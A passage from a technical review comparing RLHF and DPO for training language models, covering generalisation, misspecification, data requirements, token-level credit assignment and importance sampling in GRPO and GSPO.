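The evidence on generalisation is the most relevant to whether the token should be the unit. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a model that scored responses by their summed token log-probabilities, and a DPO model, which measures those log-probabilities against a reference policy. All three started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the DPO model the least. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many summaries. So forcing the score to be a sum over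 tokens made models worse at judging responses, even on data similar to their training data.

The case against the value of fresh samples is weaker. In the test with data from a single model, the supervised model wrote pairs of summaries and GPT-4o labelled them. Online training from the supervised model did no better than offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online run only gave new labels to the same kind of summaries. But if the advantage came only from fitting a reward first, online training should have won here too. If training on the policy's own output helps, a tie is expected, since both methods did so in this test. Swamy and colleagues accept that it is hard to rule out any of the five explanations as a contributing factor.

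### Judging may be simpler than generating

They keep the explanation that there is a generation–verification gap, where judging a response is easier than writing a good one. Computer scientists believe that many problems have this property. In a maze, for example, you can verify a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction.

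The theorem for matching classes doesn't account for this, because it compares what the two networks can represent, not which functions they learn easily. If the classes match, there are as many possible policies as reward models, so a standard counting argument would imply that both need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues therefore add the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Under this assumption, fitting a reward model yields a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. They prove that the two searches would give the same answer if DPO could be restricted to the smaller set and reinforcement learning reached its optimum. The only known way to impose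 this restriction is to fit a reward first.

For summaries, judging seems to be relatively simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger one was not clearly better. This may not extend to harder subjects. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate its own answers had limited success judging them, and training the policy on its judgements brought no improvement. The paper's main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge.

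If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, first by limiting summaries to two words, less than a tenth of the usual length. GPT-4o provided and ranked the training examples. Online training improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the recursion for q*, a shorter response has fewer steps at which the reward mixes with the reference policy's choices, and for a one-token response q* equals the reward.

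They then went back to longer summaries but made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a human-written summary of the same post. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. When they used ROUGE-L for both the labels and the final scores, online training did not improve on offline DPO. Another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

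Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. With two-word summaries, 25 samples can't differ much. A reward model that has never seen the human summary for a new post will predict ROUGE-L badly, and a bad reward model doesn't help, however hard it is to generate a summary. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points on smaller datasets doesn't settle the question either. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data, but they saw no sign of this with the data they had.

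### A good judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate than those of ordinary reward models. They dispute the explanation that a DPO model must learn to write good responses to recognise them.

To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, a model only has to multiply the reference probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and then rescale all the probabilities. If correct answers had a total probability of one in a million and δ is 2β, that total rises to about seven in a million. The model therefore almost never produces a correct answer, even though it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one.

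Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but it generated no valid routes.

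This result rules out one version of the generation–verification argument, but not the one that Swamy and colleagues defend, which concerns the amount of data needed to find a good policy. If anything, it shows how much worse a policy's output can be than its implicit ranking of responses would suggest. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a milder case on Anthropic's dialogue data. As DPO training moved the model further from the reference policy, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, while its win rate peaked and then fell. In an RLHF run with GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together, although DPO had the higher win rate while both models stayed near the reference policy.

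Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are weak because they depend too much on the exact tokens. An ordinary reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward comes from token probabilities, which compete with one another, so raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning.

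Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer a few phrases of agreement to a few phrases of disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. That is far below chance, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

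They also compared ordinary and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models did better on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrased and translated ones. Implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. On this account, too, the weakness of implicit reward models comes from having to express a judgement of the whole response through the probabilities of its tokens.

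### When one of the models is too weak

The theorem of Swamy and colleagues assumes matching classes. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what happens given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A class is too weak, or misspecified, if it doesn't contain the function to be learned.

| Class that is too weak | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Policy class only | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
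| Reward class only | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may do worse |
| Both, with matching classes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Both, with different classes | Either may win |

An example with three responses shows how DPO can do worse than RLHF. Responses A and B have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. In every policy in the class, the log-probability of C is halfway between those of A and B. The ideal policy would split nearly all its probability evenly between A and B, but no policy in this class can do that. A policy in the class can make C rare only by making A much more likely than B, or the reverse.

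RLHF learns the true rewards and then searches for the best compromise. The resulting policy almost always chooses A and has an objective value of about 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the ideal policy. DPO fits the policy to the preference probabilities for every pair. The comparison between A and C pushes the policy towards A, the comparison between B and C pushes it equally towards B, and the comparison between A and B favours neither. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 0.67.

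If the restriction instead applies to the reward model and the policy can take any form, the reward model's score for C must be the average of its scores for A and B. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score. RLHF has nothing to optimise and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches the ideal policy, at 0.96.

Shi and colleagues also analyse online DPO, with new responses labelled according to people's true preferences. Swamy and colleagues instead took labels from a reward model trained on the old pairs. With true labels, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward and policy classes are both too weak and match each other. When only the policy class is too weak, online DPO may settle on the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even with a carefully designed sampling method.

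Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, with data about the safety of answers. Another model supplied the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy but worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The weak-policy test favoured RLHF, which used the true rewards directly instead of learning them.

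It is unclear which row of the table describes large language models. The recursion for q* suggests that the policy class will be too weak more often. But developers often use reward models much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. The gap between offline DPO and online RL might narrow as policies grow. For models that judge code, *Aletheia* (2026) found that offline DPO was 23.27 points behind online GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 points behind at 14 billion.

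### How many comparisons each method needs

Real datasets are finite, so an adequate model may still learn the wrong function. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, made an early comparison of the two methods' need for data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the prompt and response, and that the policy's log-probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. With n preference pairs, the average reward falls short of the maximum by an amount of order

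√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO

plus a further term in both cases for the effect of the KL penalty.

If the reward and the policy each have d features, DPO's expression is smaller once n exceeds d/β². With 1,000 features and β = 0.1, the threshold is 100,000 pairs, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the advantage when data are scarce relative to the number of features, which they consider usual for language models. DPO can reduce its disadvantage by adjusting β to the amount of data. At the best setting, its shortfall is of order √(d_P/n), and the comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more features.

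The unit of action matters to this comparison. Nika and colleagues argue that the reward and the policy may need similar numbers of features in a contextual bandit, but that the policy can need many more in an MDP. They extend both bounds to MDPs without random transitions, such as text generation.

They also consider a reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. RLHF then has an error that more data can't remove. DPO can avoid this error by lowering β in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, if the policy class is adequate. This result agrees with the row of Shi and colleagues' table in which only the reward class is too weak.

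Shi and colleagues point out that neither method has an advantage in the simplest linear model. If the reward and the policy are linear in the same features of the whole response, they have the same best parameters, and fitting either one takes the same amount of data. A difference between the methods appears only at the level of tokens.

They construct a task in which every response has two tokens. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of its d features, so most of its coefficients are zero, and a reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy's score for the first token must also include the value of what might follow, as the recursion requires. In this task that value can depend on all d features, which makes the Q-function dense even though the reward is sparse.

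In the theorem, error means the average squared error in the predicted difference between the rewards of two responses. This error is at least of order d/n for DPO, and at most of order √((k log d)/n) for a reward model with a suitable training method. The second limit shrinks more slowly than the first as n grows, so the gap between them depends on n. The table uses d = 1,000 and k = 5 and leaves out constants. Its last column gives the fourth root of (k log d)/n, a related upper limit on how far RLHF's final policy falls short of the best one. The corresponding lower limit for DPO's policy is again of order d/n.

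| Preference pairs | DPO, at least | Reward model, at most | RLHF policy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 29,000 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.14 |

With 2,000 pairs the reward model is clearly better. The limits meet near 29,000 pairs. At 100,000, the upper limit for the reward model lies above the lower limit for DPO, so the theorem no longer shows which method is better. For the final policies, the limits already meet at about 3,000 pairs. The lower limit for DPO also requires n to be at least of order d, so the proven advantage starts around 1,000 pairs and ends at 3,000 or 29,000, depending on the measure.

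The reward model's limit also depends on training with an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the size of each coefficient and so pushes most of them to zero. The standard RLHF pipeline has no such penalty. For ordinary maximum-likelihood training of the reward model, the known upper limit is of order d/n, the same as DPO's lower limit. The result would apply to real reward models only if neural networks tended to learn simple rewards without an explicit penalty, which Swamy and colleagues also have to assume.

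Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that fitting a reward differs from fitting a policy. They trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO, using labels for either safety or general quality. As the data shrank, the ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward with both kinds of label. Swamy and colleagues found no such dependence on the amount of data when they tested summarisation, although they measured the policy's win rate and not the accuracy of the reward.

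### DPO as a misspecified estimator

In the three-response example of Shi and colleagues, DPO fails because it leaves the model unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make a model worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

DPO fits the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it occurs in the data. If some policy in the class matches every preference, the weights don't affect the result. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so usually no policy matches them all. DPO is then what statisticians call misspecified, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of models available to it, and its result is a compromise that depends on which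 responses people happened to compare.

In their example, three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Since B is the best response, θ should become negative.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, whose reward is 1 higher, so DPO sets βθ to about 1. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 0.67 and that of B, the best response, falls to 0.09. The average reward drops to about 1.85. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have set θ to −0.5 and raised the average reward to about 2.20. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would have set θ to about −1 and raised the average reward to about 2.4.

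The same preferences can therefore help or harm the model, depending on which pairs are common in the data. Better coverage by the reference policy would not help, because it already gave all three responses equal probability. The example also doesn't depend on token-level structure, since each response is a single action. A mismatch between the policy class and the reward is enough to make DPO and RLHF differ, and the token-level structure of text is one possible source of such a mismatch.

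The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that RLHF can ignore part of the reward. When the policy has few parameters, many changes to the reward have no effect on the direction in which reinforcement learning moves it. DPO goes wrong because it tries to fit that part too. AuxDPO gives every response in the data an extra number δ to absorb it, and minimises

−E[ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) ] + λ · ‖ E[ δ ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] ‖²

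Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and the last term averages over all the responses in the data. Without that term, the extra numbers could fit every preference and the policy would learn nothing. The term penalises any δ that would have changed the policy if δ had been part of the reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the example, this constraint forces A and B to have the same δ. The difference between their rewards must then come from the policy, so θ is −0.5/β whichever pairs are most common. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the RLHF solution if β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. With β = 1, AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF would.

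They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4 per cent correctly, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0. They also tested how well three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters rank correct and incorrect answers, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. The published tables compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so they don't show how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF it closes in practice.

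## Whether DPO gives credit to the right tokens

AuxDPO corrects how DPO fits whole responses, which is separate from whether DPO identifies the tokens that made a response good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO does identify these tokens, while researchers who want explicit token rewards reply that it does so poorly.

### What the theory guarantees

The score in dispute is a token's implicit reward, β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It can be computed for any two language models with the same vocabulary, even if neither was trained on preference pairs. When DPO training begins, the two models are identical, so every score is zero.

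At the exact optimum, a token's score equals its optimal advantage, which is the change in value the token causes. Perfect training on unlimited data would therefore give every token one correct score, though the true token rewards would remain unknown.

The correct scores may differ from the marks a human reader would make. Suppose a summary wrongly describes a job as "a management position". The word "management" introduces the error and gets most of the penalty, while "position" scores close to zero because it makes nothing worse. Tokens that are already likely under the reference policy can't score highly, because no probability exceeds 1 and so no score exceeds β log(1/π_ref(a|s)). If the reference policy gives the right figure in a calculation a probability of 95 per cent, that figure scores at most about 0.05β, however much the rest of the answer depends on it.

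A real DPO model is trained on limited data, and the gradient gives every token in a pair the same weight. Training can therefore distinguish important tokens from filler only through patterns across many pairs, and only measurements can show how well it does so. For example, training lowers the probability of a word that is common in rejected responses and rare in chosen ones, while its effects on words common to both largely cancel.

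### A summary with two planted errors

The original evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data and looked at its scores for individual tokens. In their main example, a Reddit user had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 in an interview, been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. They took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position.

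When Rafailov and colleagues coloured each token by its score, the two errors stood out and the other tokens kept similar values. The model picked out the second error even though the text before it already contained the first. They consider this a promising sign that DPO can combine what it has learned from different examples.

They describe the result as qualitative and call for a larger study. They give no error rate, and their discussion doesn't state whether the wrong tokens scored below their neighbours, as the theory requires, or above them. They also don't compare the errors with a harmless change. A small absolute change in a tiny probability can greatly alter its logarithm, so a correct but equally unexpected phrase might have stood out as well.

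### Why searching by likelihood is searching by reward

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the theory with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses, extends each by a token, and again keeps the most probable. With one beam, it picks the most likely token each time.

Other search methods use a reward together with a separate value function. For a text that runs from the prompt x to a state s_K, such a search maximises

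Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ] + V*(s_K)

Substituting the formula for the implicit reward makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

V*(x) + β Σₜ log π*(aₜ|sₜ)

(The published equation has a minus sign before V*(x), but this does not affect the search because the prompt is fixed.) The best partial text is therefore the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. That probability already accounts for what may follow, so the search needs no separate value function. The search maximises the reward plus β times the reference log-probability, not the reward alone.

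Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO models with three settings of β on 256 held-out prompts, using GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those that people had preferred. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over one beam, which they consider comparable to published results for search with a value function. Beam search can also help ordinary language models, so the same search on the supervised model would have shown how much of the improvement came from preference training.

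With more than five beams, the summaries became extremely long and win rates fell, despite GPT-4's known bias towards longer text. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, where a wider search finds responses whose implicit reward is too high. The identity between likelihood and reward doesn't prevent this, because it holds even when the implicit reward doesn't match what people want.

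The extreme length is still puzzling. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so a search for the most probable response should favour short ones. Many software libraries divide the log-probability by the length of the text. If the researchers' software did this, the search didn't follow the theory exactly. Either way, beam search ranks whole and partial summaries, so its success or failure doesn't show which tokens the model scored correctly.

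### Uniform scores, line breaks and rewarded errors

Later examples are less favourable to DPO. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examines two answers to a question that asks for five numbers to be sorted in descending order and the first one named. DPO gave nearly uniform scores to the tokens of both answers, although it showed some credit assignment by scoring several wrong tokens lower, including "13". Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, uses the same pair, so the two works count as one observation.

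Jiang also measured the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens in wrong passages during DPO training. The first token usually had a low probability, and later tokens had much higher ones. This fits the "management position" example, because the rest of a phrase is easy to predict given its first word. But these were the policy's own probabilities, which do not show the tokens' implicit rewards without a comparison with the reference policy.

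Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, found a different pattern in a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. DPO gave high scores to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133", or to the wrong amount "$135".

Some of this may not be a failure. The scores were rescaled to average zero, so a high score only means high relative to other tokens. If training had lowered the probability of most tokens, a line break whose probability stayed the same would appear to have been rewarded. Correct amounts may also have been too predictable to score highly. Neither explanation accounts for "$135", which should have scored low unless an earlier mistake had already made it inevitable.

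Chen, Yang and colleagues blame the use of one network both to generate text and to score tokens. They argue that a model that generates text may assign a high probability to a wrong token, and that comparing it with a reference policy adds more noise. If both models assign the same high probability to a wrong token, its score is zero and the error goes undetected. Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that learns token scores from preference pairs and does not generate text. In the same example, it gave "$135" a low score.

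Training with PPO and Q-RM raised the share of mathematics problems solved at the first attempt by an average of 5.85 percentage points over training with PPO and a reward model that scores only finished responses. That reward model could produce a worse policy even when it ranked responses more accurately than Q-RM. Accuracy at ranking whole responses is therefore a poor guide to the quality of token scores, for Q-RM and presumably for DPO.

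*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) shows why it matters whether a mistake's score is high or low. It calculates a "risk" for each token in a rejected response, which rises with the token's log-ratio between the trained and reference policies, and adds a penalty for tokens with unusually high risk. In three examples, the risk was highest on an invented attribution, wrong figures in a calculation and unhealthy advice. But a high log-ratio is a high implicit reward, so if these scores are read as credit, the model was rewarding the mistakes. In the number-sorting example, by contrast, several mistakes received less reward than other tokens.

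Ji and Wan also report that average risk fell from 0.41 with DPO to 0.25 with their method on GSM8K, and from 0.47 to 0.31 on a safety dataset. Their method penalises risk during training, so some of the fall is expected. They did not compare the risky tokens with labelled error positions, so the measurement adds little to what is known about credit assignment.

### How token scores change during training

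*Se-DPO* (August 2026) gives the broadest measurement so far of DPO's own token scores. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with standard DPO on 2,000 preference examples, tracked the scores in 200 samples across 15 checkpoints, and ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Only 56 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, though chance alone would give 20 per cent. The ranking moved gradually towards its final order.

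The paper's lower figure for this overlap, about a third, comes from a separate run and describes the weights that Se-DPO learns rather than DPO scores. A small network calculates these weights from the size of each token's score and the reference policy's uncertainty at that point. The correlation between each checkpoint's weights and the final weights rose from 0.493 to 1.0, but the last value was guaranteed because the final checkpoint was compared with itself.

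*Se-DPO* suggests that odd results, such as high scores for line breaks, reflect early training rather than a permanent limitation of DPO. The evidence for this is weak, because scores stabilise when a model stops changing, whether or not they are correct. A ranking that ignores the sign of the scores also can't distinguish a penalised error from a rewarded one, and none of the samples had labelled errors.

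The paper identifies one source of noise. The researchers measured how much each token's score varied over the second half of training and compared this with the reference policy's entropy, a measure of how widely that policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The rank correlation was 0.86, so DPO's scores tended to be least stable where the reference policy was least certain. The relationship was weaker for tokens with large scores, so uncertainty doesn't account for all of the pattern.

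Training with the learned weights improved some results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.8 per cent with DPO, 41.2 with weights fixed early in training and 50.6 with weights that kept changing. After correction for length, the win rate was 47.4 per cent with the changing weights and 38.2 with DPO. This suggests that the scores contain some useful information, especially later in training.

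However, the same model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded out of ten, fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9. A version trained with different labels scored above 9 on writing but only 3.9 on mathematics, 4.6 on coding and 4.5 on reasoning. Better token weights might be expected to help most in these last three subjects, where a single token often decides whether an answer is correct. The paper doesn't break down DPO's score by subject, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed to the low scores.

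Other ways of weighting tokens have had mixed results too. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a supervised Llama-3-8B model. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, DPO reached 22.9 per cent, TDPO reached 12.0 per cent, and TI-DPO, which derives weights from gradients and token positions, reached 9.9 per cent. TDPO and TI-DPO were run without the tuned settings used for DPO.

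Their own method weights each token by how much attention the model pays to it while judging which of two responses is better. It scored 21.6 per cent on the same test, but beat DPO by 49.7 to 38.5 on Arena-Hard. For this model, seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "True" and "No". Such words may matter to a verdict, but they are not necessarily where a response went right or wrong. A better benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right tokens.

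### Log-ratios as rewards for steps of reasoning

If log-ratios do identify good and bad tokens, they should be useful in long solutions to mathematics problems. A process reward scores the steps of a solution, whereas an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Labelling the steps for a process reward usually takes people or extra computation, but log-ratios can be computed from any pair of models without these labels.

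Cui, Yuan and colleagues developed this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), with a method called PRIME. According to *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), PRIME trains a separate language model on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, so no one has to label individual steps. It uses that model's log-ratios as token rewards, combines them with the outcome reward, and keeps updating the model as the policy changes.

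Wu and colleagues reproduced PRIME and compared it with GRPO, which rewards only the outcome, and with their own method, SPRO. They trained the same starting model with each method for 432 steps on the same data. Average accuracy across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 32.3 per cent for GRPO, 33.4 for PRIME and 36.6 for SPRO. PRIME's process rewards therefore improved average accuracy by about one point over GRPO, though PRIME did slightly worse than GRPO on three of the seven benchmarks.

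SPRO drops the separate model and takes log-ratios from the policy being trained. It adds them up from the start of the response to the current token, then subtracts the average total at the same position in other responses to the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested these steps separately.

| Process reward for each token | Accuracy at step 120 (%) | Step 160 | Step 400 | Step 412 | Step 596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
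| Its own log-ratio | 35.6 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| Running total of log-ratios | 33.8 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 11.1 | – |
| Running total minus the average at that position (SPRO) | 33.8 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

Training collapsed when the reward was the single-token log-ratio, the quantity that is supposed to assign credit. One possible reason is that this reward adds the log-ratio, while the usual KL penalty subtracts it, so a policy that has drifted towards a token is rewarded for the drift and drifts further. Since the scores came from a policy still in training, the collapse does not show that a finished DPO model would give equally bad rewards.

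SPRO's success isn't good evidence for token credit either. Its running total reflects all of the text so far, so a sound step after a bad start may still receive a low value. Wu and colleagues justify using the policy as its own reward model with the theorem that every language model is optimal for some reward, but that reward could be the wrong one. RTO's gains with a fixed DPO model are better evidence that log-ratios can help a policy learn, though they are also indirect.

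### A test with known errors

A direct test would use many responses in which the positions of the errors are known. Researchers could take correct solutions, change one token in each to introduce an error, and check whether a DPO model gives that token an unusually low score. They would also need to test harmless changes of wording, to see whether low scores indicate errors or just unexpected tokens. The reference policy's own probability for each token is a natural baseline. If low probability alone finds the errors equally well, preference training has not improved error detection.

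*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) applies a similar procedure to a critic that learned only from rewards for whole sequences. The researchers corrupted one token of a correct solution and measured how the critic's output changed at every position. The critic responded to local errors, but they caution that this doesn't amount to full credit assignment. They also point out that one wrong answer token can be enough to make a solution fail, while one correct token can't make it succeed. A test of DPO should therefore report results for good and bad tokens separately.

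People could provide the labels for such a test by marking the words they consider wrong. But a person might mark all of "management position", while the optimal advantage falls mainly on its first word. For problems with checkable answers, sampling could provide labels closer to the theory. The reference policy would complete the text many times from just before a token and again from just after it, and a program would check the answers.

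Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 1. If 60 per cent of completions sampled from just before the token are correct, and 10 per cent of those sampled from just after it, the value falls from log(0.6e + 0.4), or 0.71, to log(0.1e + 0.9), or 0.16. The token's correct score is then −0.55. The same program would have to label the pairs used to train the DPO model. If it always prefers the correct answer, the pairs contain no information about the size of the reward, so a fair comparison would set the order of the scores against the order of the labels.

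*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a way to find relevant tokens that takes less compute than sampling completions at every position. A model processes the same response twice, once with information from the program that checks it, such as a database error message, and once without. Each token's relevance is the difference between the model's two predictions at that point. These scores depend on how well the model uses the information, and a large difference doesn't by itself show whether the token helped or harmed the response. Researchers would still have to check a sample of the scores against human marks or completed solutions.

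## When token-level updates improve a whole-response reward

Methods such as GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, which is correct on average if the current policy generated the response. But developers often train on responses from a slightly older policy and have to correct for the difference. They can correct for each token or for the whole response, and the two corrections give different updates.

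### Why older samples need new weights

Long responses are slow to generate, and extra computers don't make a single response finish sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch, split it into smaller ones and update the policy after each. By the last update, the responses come from a policy several steps old. In asynchronous training, some computers generate responses while others update the policy, so a single response may contain text from several versions of the policy. Developers also usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities even for the same policy.

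Importance sampling corrects for such differences by giving each sample a new weight. If an older policy μ wrote the responses, the average reward R of the current policy π is

E_π[ R(x, y) ] = E_μ[ ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) · R(x, y) ]

The fraction is the importance ratio of the response, so a response that has become twice as likely counts twice as much.

In the two-token language from earlier, suppose the reference policy wrote the responses and the current policy is the optimal one. The probability of AA has risen from 0.25 to 0.6, so its ratio is 2.4, the product of its tokens' ratios (1.6 for the first A and 1.5 for the second).

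### The token objective as an approximation

The ratio of a long response is a product of thousands of numbers, so it can become extremely large or small. Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team consider it impractical for this reason, and in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* they explain why token ratios can take its place. Write the ratio of token t as 1 + δₜ. If every δₜ is small, the products of two or more of them are negligible, and

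π(y|x) / μ(y|x) = ∏ₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

The sum on the right has the same gradient as the sum of the token ratios. Replacing the response's ratio with this sum therefore changes the gradient from

E_μ[ ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) · R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ) ]

to

E_μ[ Σₜ ( π(yₜ|sₜ) / μ(yₜ|sₜ) ) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ) ]

The reward still applies to the whole response, but each token is now weighted by its own ratio. The two gradients are identical when π equals μ. When π is close to μ, the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective.

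The approximation gets worse as small changes accumulate. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the response's exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. If each has a ratio of 1.001, the exact ratio is 2.72 and the approximation is 2.00. This is an extreme case because all the changes go in the same direction. If ratios of 1.001 and 0.999 were equally likely at each token, independently of the others, they would mostly cancel, and the response's ratio would typically be within about 3 per cent of one.

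### Keeping a 30-billion-parameter model stable

Zheng and colleagues conclude that token-level training needs small gaps between the program that generates responses and the one that trains the model, and between the old policy and the current one. Both gaps are harder to control in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The two programs may use different experts for the same text, and an update may change which experts are used. Routing Replay makes the model reuse the earlier selection during training. This brings the ratios closer to one, but developers are then training a slightly different policy from the one they will later use.

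The experiments tested these ideas on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,096 mathematics problems and rewarding only correct final answers. They took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Generation used lower numerical precision than training, to widen the gap between the programs used for generation and training. The basic algorithm was REINFORCE with token ratios and the average reward for each prompt as the baseline.

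With one update per batch, this basic algorithm was the most stable and scored highest. When the researchers removed the correction for the gap between the two programs, training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's contribution by its length kept training stable but lowered performance. The theory predicts this drop, because the result no longer approximates the whole-response objective. Routing Replay brought no benefit here.

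With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay. Runs with two or four updates collapsed early if either was left out. Replaying the experts that the training program had chosen worked better at two updates, while replaying those used during generation worked better at four and eight. Stable runs reached similar peak scores whatever the number of updates, so staleness seems to have affected the risk of collapse more than the model's final quality.

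The results fit the theory, but they don't test the approximation directly. No run used the exact ratio for the whole response, so the experiments can't show how much the approximation reduces performance.

### GRPO and GSPO

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO then multiplies the advantage by each token's probability ratio, clips the ratio as PPO does, and averages over the response.

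Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper published five months before the one on stability, called GRPO's objective "ill-posed". Their reasoning was that importance sampling relies on averaging many samples, whereas GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution. They argued that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the response. Their method, GSPO, therefore gives each response a single ratio:

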